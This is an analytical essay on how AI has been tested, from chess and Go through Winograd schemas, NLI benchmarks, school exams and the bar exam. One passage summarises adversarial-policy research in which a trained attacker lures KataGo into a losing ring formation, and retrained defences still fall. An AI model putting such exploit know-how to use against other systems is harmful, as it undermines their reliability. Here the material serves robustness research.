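Hofstadter and McDermott both compared computer chess to flight. Hofstadter said that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. They could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it was thinking, because Hofstadter used "thinking" to mean a way of finding moves, while McDermott used it to mean the result. The dispute matters less for testing than it seems to, because a tester wants to know what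 else the machine can do, and both men would have said that it could do almost nothing else.

McCarthy's complaint was about the research. If geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, he wrote, we would have some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies". McCarthy named three things that people do at the board and that programs would need for harder problems:

- People consider only some of the moves.
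- They reject a move by analogy with one that failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program did this too, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times over.
- They divide the board into regions, study each one and then consider how the regions affect each other.

To illustrate the last of these, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs like Deep Blue couldn't search it deeply. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. He was right that champion-level play needed far less computing than Deep Blue used. Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, would be rated around 3000 on a 1997 home computer, compared with about 2800 for Kasparov. But Stockfish is still a search program that can only play chess, so reducing the computing needed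 didn't by itself produce the general methods McCarthy hoped for.

Ensmenger also argues that deep search won tournaments so reliably that it drew researchers away from methods with wider uses, and that computer chess produced no new theory of thought or computation. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, but tournament programmers only needed the moves to be good. Schaeffer's complaint at the 1991 panel that a programmer could always gain more by making a program 10% faster than by starting a long project on learning gives Ensmenger's argument some support.

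Ensmenger is less convincing when he extends the claim to AI as a whole. The same panel said that AI researchers had little appreciation for computer chess, and one member, David Wilkins, said it had received little funding. Most AI researchers were ignoring computer chess, so it can't have misdirected their work much. Wilkins also listed ideas that had spread from chess to other areas, including search techniques and ways of enumerating positions in a database.

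### The AI effect

The habit McCorduck noticed, of denying that a machine is thinking once it has succeeded, is now called the AI effect, and some people saw it in the reaction to Deep Blue. According to *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, probably no one in 1974 would have said you could play chess without being intelligent, but once Deep Blue had won, chess became "just a game" with well-defined rules, unlike real life.

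The charge of changing the test fits some critics, but others had made the point about rules long before. Dreyfus made it in 1965, using the example of betting on horses. In 1991, six years before the match, Wilkins listed problems that don't arise in chess, such as noisy information, actions that fail and new kinds of events. He expected AI researchers to learn little from the last few hundred rating points, even if a computer beat the champion.

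Giving up a premise after it fails isn't always unfair either. Once Deep Blue had refuted Hofstadter's premise, it was sensible to stop treating chess as a proxy for general intelligence, at least in machines. It becomes unfair when a critic insists the next test will be decisive and then abandons that one too, without ever saying what a machine could do to change their mind.

### Moravec's paradox

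In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had written more broadly that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that our ancestors evolved these skills over hundreds of millions of years, so we use them without noticing how hard they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec suspected that it only seems difficult because we are still bad at it.

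The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes nearly all of this in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that the usual examples come from a biased one. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely mention these tasks because they find them dull or hopeless. Leaving them out inevitably makes it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

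Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of something machines couldn't do until it improved dramatically around 2012. His own explanation is that symbolic reasoning programs did well in closed domains, where the rules are completely specified, and failed outside them.

I think Narayanan is right that the paradox can't serve as a general law, and his distinction explains the chess result better than evolution does.

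Despite the objection, Moravec's contrast supports the narrower claim that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is to program.

### Go

Go looked like a better test of machine intelligence than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. Go has the same constraints as chess but many more possible moves. A typical position offers about 250, so an eight-ply search with alpha–beta pruning would leave about 7.8 billion final positions to score in the best case, compared with 1.6 million in chess. Each position is also harder to score, because all the stones are alike and counting them is a poor guide to who is winning.

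Many researchers concluded that a Go program would need something closer to human thought. Wilkins told the 1991 panel that a successful symbolic program would have to plan, pursue goals and reason visually. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that Go made it "absolutely necessary" to divide the board into regions, which nobody knew how to make computers do well. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best human players. By 2011 the leading programs had reached the level of an advanced amateur, according to Ensmenger. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs, told Wired in 2014 that beating a top professional might take another ten years.

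AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. David Silver and colleagues explained how it worked in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They first trained a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on 30 million positions from games between people. It learned to predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The researchers used these games to train a second network to estimate who would win from any position.

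During a game, the first network suggested moves worth exploring and the second helped score the positions they led to. This was Shannon's type B strategy, but AlphaGo learned its judgement from examples, whereas Shannon had wanted programmers to write it down. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### Learning without human games

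AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, used no human games at all. It started with the rules and random play, and a single network produced both p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result. The search then explored mainly those moves that had high probabilities or had scored well so far. After many visits to the better moves, it had a new set of probabilities, π, which were usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero chose its moves from π and played the game to its result, z, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

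(z − v)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π log p,

along with a small term that kept its numbers from growing too large. The first part is the error in forecasting the result. The second gets smaller as p comes closer to π, so the network learns to guess at once what the search had to work out. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess after only nine hours of training and 44 million games. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, using the same method.

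Chollet's point about Deep Blue's engineers applies less to AlphaZero, since nobody gave it the value of a rook. But its method still depends on a constrained task, where it can simulate the rules exactly, compute the result and make millions of attempts without harming anyone. What it learned also didn't carry over between games, so DeepMind had to train a separate network for each one. AlphaZero is evidence of a general way to master such games, but not of a general ability to handle new situations.

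### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether a program that never loses to people understands Go. They trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a free program that learned largely as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength.

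Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually failed to react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

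The obvious repair was to train KataGo on the trap. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tried this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Each defence helped against the old attackers, so the researchers trained new ones:

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on examples of the trap | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
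| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People have blind spots too, and no human professional has had to play millions of games, without learning from them, while an attacker looked for a weakness. The losses alone therefore don't show that KataGo never understood Go. But its mistake was a basic one. Beginners soon learn to check whether a group of stones is in danger, and they can check a ring as easily as any other shape. KataGo had apparently learned something that works for the shapes it usually meets. Its results against ordinary opponents were excellent evidence of how it would do against similar players, but not against someone trying something strange.

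### Language models at the chessboard

Unlike chess engines, general language models are not built mainly to play chess, and they have to learn even the rules from text. Some fail to do so. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a chess model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that lost every game against the weakest setting of Stockfish because it repeatedly made illegal moves.

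Their chess has not improved in step with their other abilities. The same paper cites a 2023 estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a respectable club player's rating. Yet when *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated newer models against a chess program, only OpenAI's o3, on its low setting, did better than the average Chess.com user, whose rating is about 611. These numbers come from different opponents and scales, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns that ratings from different papers can't be fairly compared. But the difference in scale alone is unlikely to explain a gap of over a thousand points. How a model was trained and how the tester presents the game probably matter a great deal.

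By late 2026 general models were much stronger. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) compares them with Queen, a small language model from Princeton that plays chess and explains its moves. Each model played 32 games against engines of known strength. Queen's rating was 2697 on the Lichess website's scale, and its predicted win rate was 97.4% against the general model Sol and 94.6% against Gemini. Under the Elo formula, these rates imply ratings of about 2070 for Sol and 2200 for Gemini, higher than those of most players on the site.

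Queen has only 4 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody would expect it to outdo Gemini at much besides chess. Its lead at chess comes from a borrowed component. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) describes how a network taken from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero processes the board position, and the language model turns its output into a move and an explanation. The network rates 2987 by itself. Without it, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. A ranking of these systems' general ability based on chess would therefore put Queen first because of the borrowed network.

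Chess may be more informative as a way to compare general models. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run a Game Arena in which these models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of deception and persuasion. In February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all three rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Chess shares little with Werewolf apart from the need to plan, so the same models leading in both is some evidence of a common ability. The evidence is limited because the two models are closely related and come from the same developer, and training them on games would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need to know how much chess each model had practised, or give all of them a game that none had seen before. Wilkins suggested the second approach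 in 1991, proposing that testers change how the pieces move, tell the programs the new rules at the start of the match, and see which of them can still play.

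## 2011–2022: Language puzzles and school exams are tried

After Deep Blue, chess was no longer much use as a test of general intelligence, and language looked more promising. Few people play chess well, and those who don't are no less intelligent, but almost everyone can follow a conversation. Understanding a sentence also takes context from outside the sentence, and Dreyfus had considered this the real difficulty for machines.

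Alan Turing proposed a language test in 1950. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. It proved hard to score, and contest organisers declared winners that clearly weren't intelligent, such as the chatbot Eugene Goostman. Quiz questions are much easier to score. IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 after an enormous effort, but Davis couldn't see what the victory had contributed to AI. Researchers wanted a test that they could score like a quiz but that a program couldn't pass by looking things up.

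### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2011. In its best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too large, and the candidate has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if you change "large" to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Levesque named these sentence pairs after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example in which city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate it.

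Levesque's argument was a new version of the "no other route" premise. The grammar doesn't help people decide what "it" means, so they use their knowledge that an object won't fit into a container if the object is too big or the container too small. A program that answered as well as people would therefore need common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that nobody has to learn at school.

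Levesque also tried to close off the other routes, which nobody had done for chess. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it will be right only half the time. Levesque excluded two further kinds of giveaway:

- Only one of the nouns makes sense with the changed word. If women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, "they" can't be the pills.
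- One of the nouns often appears with the changed word. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could choose the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

These rules made the items hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three pairs an hour. The standard collection has only 285 sentences, and researchers often use just the first 273. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of the test, which Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern had helped to create. The table combines the paper's figures with one for 2018 from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). People get about 95% of the items right.

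| Date | Items | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 similar pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 273 sentences | 90.1% |

The 2016 score came from the only contest ever held. Most of the six entrants had given their programs the particular facts needed for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones. The 2019 scores came from language models, which can replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and calculate which version is more probable as text. The researchers who reached 90.1% had also trained their model on similar items from a collection of about 44,000 that they had paid online workers to write.

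Several people had predicted this kind of result. In February 2011 Hofstadter, who in 1979 had overestimated how intelligent a chess champion program would have to be, e-mailed Davis that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he reached 72.5%. McCorduck's complaint that critics change the test after a machine passes it therefore doesn't apply to Hofstadter or Hovy.

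After machines beat the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues concluded that it had been natural for people and easy to score, but not an adequate test of common sense. They admitted they had assumed that machines would have to resolve pronouns as people do. Part of their evidence was that some items gave away the answer despite Levesque's rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed, and people usually repair roofs and remove trees. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 items like this among the 273. But these items can explain only a small part of the machines' success. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%, which is roughly the best result of 2018 but far below 90%.

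Yanai Elazar and colleagues provided better evidence. When they made the scoring stricter and corrected for the remaining giveaways and for what the models had picked up in training, the models' accuracy dropped significantly. But they studied only models trained on examples of the task, so their results are weaker evidence about later models that had no such training. Other researchers found that models which chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation.

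Kocijan and colleagues go further and doubt that any benchmark of many small items of one kind can test common sense. They also wrote in 2022 that language models often gave nonsensical answers. Models have improved so much since then that this part of their case is out of date, but their criticism of the test still holds. A model with common sense and one without it could both have scored 90%, so a tester couldn't use the score to distinguish them.

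### How researchers found shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in the test items that yields right answers without the target ability. Researchers can look for shortcuts by removing information that a candidate should need and checking whether a program can still answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) did this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with two popular benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI. In both, a system reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true, might be true or can't be true.

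To build SNLI, researchers had shown photo captions to paid online workers and asked them to write one sentence that must be true, one that might be true, and one that can't be true. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock, that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and that she was not taking money for any of them.

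This task should be impossible without the caption. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program on the workers' sentences alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It answered 67.0% of the SNLI items correctly, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common answer.

The program could do this because the workers had taken the easiest way to write each kind of sentence. To write a false one, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Sentences with the word "cat" also tended to be false, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. To write a true sentence, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". To write one that might be true, they added a reason or purpose, which made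 the sentence longer. They may have learned some of these habits from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence about two dogs running through a field.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the items into easy ones, which the one-sentence program had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems relied heavily on the workers' habits and were less capable than researchers had thought. Their conclusion is fair, but the 72.7% score is evidence that the system also used the caption. On the hard items the telltale words point to a wrong answer, so a system that used nothing else would have got nearly all of them wrong.

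Deleting the easy items wouldn't solve the problem. If you remove every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is true or might be true. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that one sentence was often enough to predict the answer to items the models had written. Researchers were still looking for ways to make models rely less on these patterns in 2026 (*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*).

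Gururangan's team suggested balancing the telltale words across the answers instead. A year later, Niven and Kao (2019) showed how much difference this can make in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, using a test of arguments by Ivan Habernal and colleagues. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the candidate must choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

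In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), Habernal's team inferred from the failures of its own programs that nobody could solve the task just by looking at which words occur. Google's language model BERT later scored 77% in the best of 20 runs, compared with an average of 80% for people without training. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this score because the items seemed to require knowledge about things like monopolies and search engines that nobody had given BERT.

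They found that in 64% of the items only one of the two statements contained the word "not", and that this statement was the right choice 61% of the time. Someone who always picked it and guessed on the other items would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57.

One word gives only a small advantage, but BERT could combine many such clues. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to judge, its best score was still 71%.

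They then added a copy of every item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right choice is that all other search engines redirect to it. The two statements stay the same but the answer changes, so a model that uses only the statements will get exactly one of the two versions right. On this balanced test, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

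Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their experiment supports this conclusion for BERT trained on 1,210 examples, but it doesn't show what a model might learn from more or better training data. Nobody could have seen the problem from the original score, just as KataGo's weakness didn't show in ordinary games of Go.

### The case for school exams

Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI thought that the items in the Winograd challenge were so similar that a specialised trick might work on all of them. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* (2016), they proposed standardised school tests in science and mathematics instead. The public understands these tests, the marks allow comparison with people, and the questions range from very easy to very hard, so researchers can make gradual progress. A program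 would have to take each exam exactly as written.

Clark and Etzioni argued that the variety of questions would protect exams from shortcuts. A search engine can find the word for the movement of soil by wind or water (erosion). It is less useful for choosing the best surface for a roller-skate race from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass, because "sand" often occurs with "surface" and "grass" with "race". In arithmetic, a team that won five games and lost three has played eight, but a boy who had eight balloons and lost two has six left. The program has to add in the first case and subtract in the second, although both questions contain "lost". Clark and Etzioni claimed only that a program that passed would have several important skills, not that it would be intelligent.

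Davis had already objected that exam writers leave out what everyone knows, and he checked how much this mattered. In a 75-question practice paper for the SAT physics test, a US university admissions exam, he found only eight questions that drew on knowledge of the everyday world, mostly in minor ways. Some questions rewarded a lack of such knowledge. A New York science exam for nine- and ten-year-olds gave the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asked for a prediction for the fifth. The expected answer was 54. Davis pointed out that it's much easier to write a program that continues the sequence than to give a program the knowledge that weather doesn't work like this.

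Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test common sense indirectly. In one question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical plant in a dark room, and the candidate has to say what the experiment tests. To answer "light", the candidate has to know that a plant gets light near a sunny window but not in a dark room. They also warned that researchers who write their own common-sense questions may test only their own idea of common sense.

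Davis (2015) nevertheless proposed such questions in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*. Examples include whether the horses of a farmer who died more than 200 years ago are still alive, and where Ed was born if his mother was in Los Angeles at the time and his father was in Boston.

Clark and Etzioni's examples show that people use common sense to answer exam questions, but the dispute was about whether a program has to. Davis thought that a program could pass with very little common sense. But he wrote in 2014 that statistics about surface features of the text couldn't solve the problems, and that a solution would almost certainly take major advances in reasoning and in representing knowledge.

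### Aristo's result on New York science exams

Clark and Etzioni's program, Aristo, took the science part of New York's Regents exams. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports its 2019 scores.

| Exam | Score reported in 2016 | Score reported in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 8 (age 13–14) | 63% | over 90% |
| Grade 12 (age 17–18) | 41% | over 83% |

Progress was faster than many people expected. *A Survey of Question Answering for Math and Science Problem* (2017) judged that AI had "a long way to go" on standardised tests, and suggested that the lack of results might mean learning from data wasn't enough. Two years later Aristo succeeded with the help of new language models, which learn from data. Its success also cast doubt on Davis's forecast about the methods needed, at least for this kind of question.

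But Aristo was scored only on multiple-choice questions that didn't require interpreting a picture, map or other diagram. In 2016 Clark and Etzioni had insisted on including diagrams because spatial reasoning is basic to intelligence, and they had reported that 45–65% of the questions on the Regents science exams needed them. If half the questions on an exam had diagrams, a program that got none of those right and 90% of the others would score 45%. The "A" in the title is therefore a mark for only the questions that Aristo could attempt. *From F to A on the New York Regents Science Exams*, the magazine version of the paper, acknowledges that the result is not a full solution to general question answering.

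The result also doesn't answer Davis's main objection. If the exam has no question about whether a watermelon can be folded, we can't tell from a score of 90% whether Aristo would answer one correctly.

### A robot applies to the University of Tokyo

In 2011 Noriko Arai of Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot project to attempt a harder exam ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo). According to Fujitsu, which worked on the mathematics, the program was to get high marks in the national multiple-choice exam by the 2016 financial year and qualify for the University of Tokyo by the 2021 financial year. To qualify, it would also need to pass the university's own written exam.

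Japanese exam companies report results as T-scores, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. In a mock national exam in 2016, the program scored 525 points in total against an average of 454.8, a T-score of 57.1 (National Institute of Informatics, 2016). If marks follow a bell curve, that is better than about three-quarters of candidates. The score would have given the program at least an 80% chance of admission to some course at each of 512 private and 23 public universities, but it was too low for the University of Tokyo.

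The program was much better at some subjects than others. In 2015, it got a T-score of 66.5 in multiple-choice world history by matching the answer options against textbooks (National Institute of Informatics, 2015). In a 2016 mock of Tokyo's written mathematics exam for science students, it solved four of the six problems completely. Its T-score was 76.2, which would put it in the top half a per cent, up from 44.3 on a similar paper the year before. The National Institute of Informatics (2016) explains that one part of the system interpreted the wording of each problem and another did the algebra. Once the first part had turned a problem into formulas, the rest was the kind of constrained task that computers do well.

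Reading was harder for the program. In November 2016, the project gave up on getting it into the University of Tokyo, after its overall result had barely changed in a year. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

English soon became a less convincing example of this limit. Arai, Anai and colleagues report in *Can a robot get into the University of Tokyo?* that the program scored 95 out of 200 in a mock English exam in 2014, about the national average. By 2019 the project's English team had a system that could score 185 on that year's national exam. But the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* shows how much of this came from preparing for particular types of question. A straightforward use of the latest language models scored 154. For questions about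 which sentence doesn't belong in a passage, the team made many practice items by reordering ordinary texts, and the system went from 6 right out of 15 to all 15. For pronunciation questions, it looked the words up in a dictionary. Leaflets, charts and everyday conversations remained difficult.

General models have since passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exams, which the project could not do. A Japanese company, LifePrompt, gave the exams to OpenAI's models, and teachers from a large cram school marked the written answers. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (2026) reports that a model failed in 2024, another passed in 2025, and ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking beat the best human applicants in 2026, scoring 503 out of 550 in the science exam against their 453. The first pass came about three years after Arai's original deadline. The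 2026 model had a perfect score in mathematics but got only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. World history had been one of Todai Robot's best subjects when it only had to choose an answer, which suggests that multiple-choice results can overstate a system's ability.

Exams without essays are no longer much of a test for AI. In an informal trial in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam (Jung, 2026, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*).

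### MMLU, MATH and the 2021 forecasts

Aristo and Todai Robot were built for their exams, so a good score was no reason to expect them to do well on other tasks. With larger language models, researchers could give many exams to a system that nobody had designed for any of them. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, usually called MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and other fields. Each subject comes with only five sample questions to show a model what to do, so the model has to rely mostly on what it learned from general text. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, so contamination is also possible.

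A good MMLU score is better evidence of broad knowledge than Aristo's score was, because a trick that works for one type of science question won't help much across 57 subjects. It is still weak evidence of how well a system can write essays or find out facts missing from the question.

MATH, a set of difficult high-school mathematics problems, followed in 2021. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. Its creators found that larger models did only slightly better, and expected substantial progress to require new algorithms as well as more computing power. At least one person told them the set was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models at the time.

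In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose group had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters competed for prize money, and their first deadline was 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
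| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, when they predicted 52%. Both the MATH and the MMLU results fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely. Steinhardt was also surprised, as he had thought even their 52% forecast remarkably high.

The forecasters had some excuses. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and the website limited how much uncertainty they could express. They had few earlier results to go on, none of them from models that had written out their working step by step. The 50.3% result on MATH appeared on the day of the deadline, and the forecast would have looked much better if the result had appeared a day later. But Steinhardt had paid a separate group with a good record about $2,500 for a forecast without these limits on uncertainty, and that group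 put the chance of MATH scores above 50.3% at only about one in four, even by 2026.

Scores on MATH and MMLU therefore rose faster than expected, and unlike for chess, we have dated forecasts made beforehand that show this. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast. The forecasts were also about scores, so we can't use them to determine whether the models needed less ability than people had supposed.

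Both tests are now too easy to distinguish between the best models, and in mathematics even much harder contests no longer do so reliably. Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition for young people.

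## 2023–2026: Language models pass the bar exam

The bar exam measures what candidates have learned and also controls entry to the legal profession, so when a language model passed it in 2023, many people asked whether the model could do a lawyer's work. The answer depends partly on the model and partly on how well the exam measures a person's ability to do that work.

### What the exam contains

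Most states use the Uniform Bar Examination, which is produced by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit. The exam has three parts and lasts twelve hours over two days (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, 2024).

| Part | Tasks | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 |
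| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

Multiple-choice questions carry half of the bar exam's 400 points, essays 30% and performance tasks 20%. A strong result in one part can make up for a weak one in another. Candidates have 1 minute and 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question and half an hour for each essay. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273, so 265 points is enough in Alabama but not in Arizona. Most candidates have spent seven years in higher education and then weeks or months preparing for the exam, and about one in five still fails at the first attempt.

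The multiple-choice questions usually tell a short story. In a published sample, a man sues a railroad because a train hit his car at a crossing, and the dispute is over whether the train sounded its whistle. A woman who lives nearby was out that day, but she can testify that the train always whistles when she is at home. The candidate has to decide whether the court should hear her. (It should, because her testimony is evidence of a routine practice.)

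### How well the exam predicts a lawyer's work

The latest version of the bar exam is meant to measure minimum competence in newly licensed lawyers, according to The Bar Examiner (2026), NCBE's magazine. Gayle Murphy, a senior official of the California bar, said that the bar exam is "not designed to predict success as a lawyer" and that it confirms what candidates learned at law school (quoted in AccessLex's *Building Bar Skills NextGen Assessment Research Assumptions Predicting Bar Passage*, 2024).

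NCBE's main evidence concerns content validity. It surveys new lawyers about the tasks they do and bases the exam on their answers, as its *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* explains. But some of those tasks don't fit into a written exam. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman list several in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, including counselling clients, investigating facts and negotiating.

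Researchers had paid little attention to whether bar exam scores predict lawyers' later performance until *Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Scott, Goggin and colleagues. The study combined Nevada's exam results with a survey of recently admitted lawyers and a survey of the supervisors, colleagues and judges who knew their work. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does bar exam performance predict subsequent success as a lawyer?* (2024), neither the multiple-choice scores nor the essay scores had much relationship with ratings of the lawyers' effectiveness. The exception, according to Nevada Lawyer (2023), was that judges' ratings correlated modestly with scores on the written parts.

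One reason for the weak relationship is that everyone in the study had passed. Removing the lowest scorers from a group shrinks any correlation within it, as may also have happened with the ranked chess players in Burgoyne's review. We can estimate how much this matters. If scores and effectiveness both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r among all candidates, the correlation among those who pass is

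ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the spread of scores among those who pass divided by the spread among everyone. If the bottom fifth fail, u is about 0.76, and a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.32. So the missing candidates could hide part of a real relationship, but they could hardly make a strong one negligible. Inconsistent ratings would weaken it further.

The Nevada study is good evidence that a higher score doesn't identify the better of two licensed lawyers. We can't learn from it whether the people who failed would have been worse lawyers, because they never practised, so the exam could still keep out the least competent. But in that case, a machine's exact score or its rank among human candidates would mean little, even if we could interpret it in the same way as a person's.

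### GPT-3.5 and a forecast

In December 2022 two law professors, Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, gave the multiple-choice part of the bar exam to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). They bought NCBE's practice material and tried seven ways of posing the questions. Asking the model to rank its best three answers worked best. With the most favourable settings, GPT-3.5 got 50.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student.

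The model ranked the right answer among its top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and 75%. Bommarito and Katz concluded that the model had often learned the relevant law and that tricky wording might account for some of its errors. When they trained it on 200 practice questions, it performed worse.

Bommarito and Katz wrote that they hadn't expected such a good result, despite thousands of hours spent on related tasks over two decades. They now thought it quite possible that a model would pass within "0-18 months", and one did in less than three. Their forecast has a known date, but it doesn't show that models passed sooner than people expected, because the two had already seen GPT-3.5's results and heard rumours about its successor. We have little evidence of what experts thought before that, beyond their own recollection of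 being surprised.

### GPT-4's score

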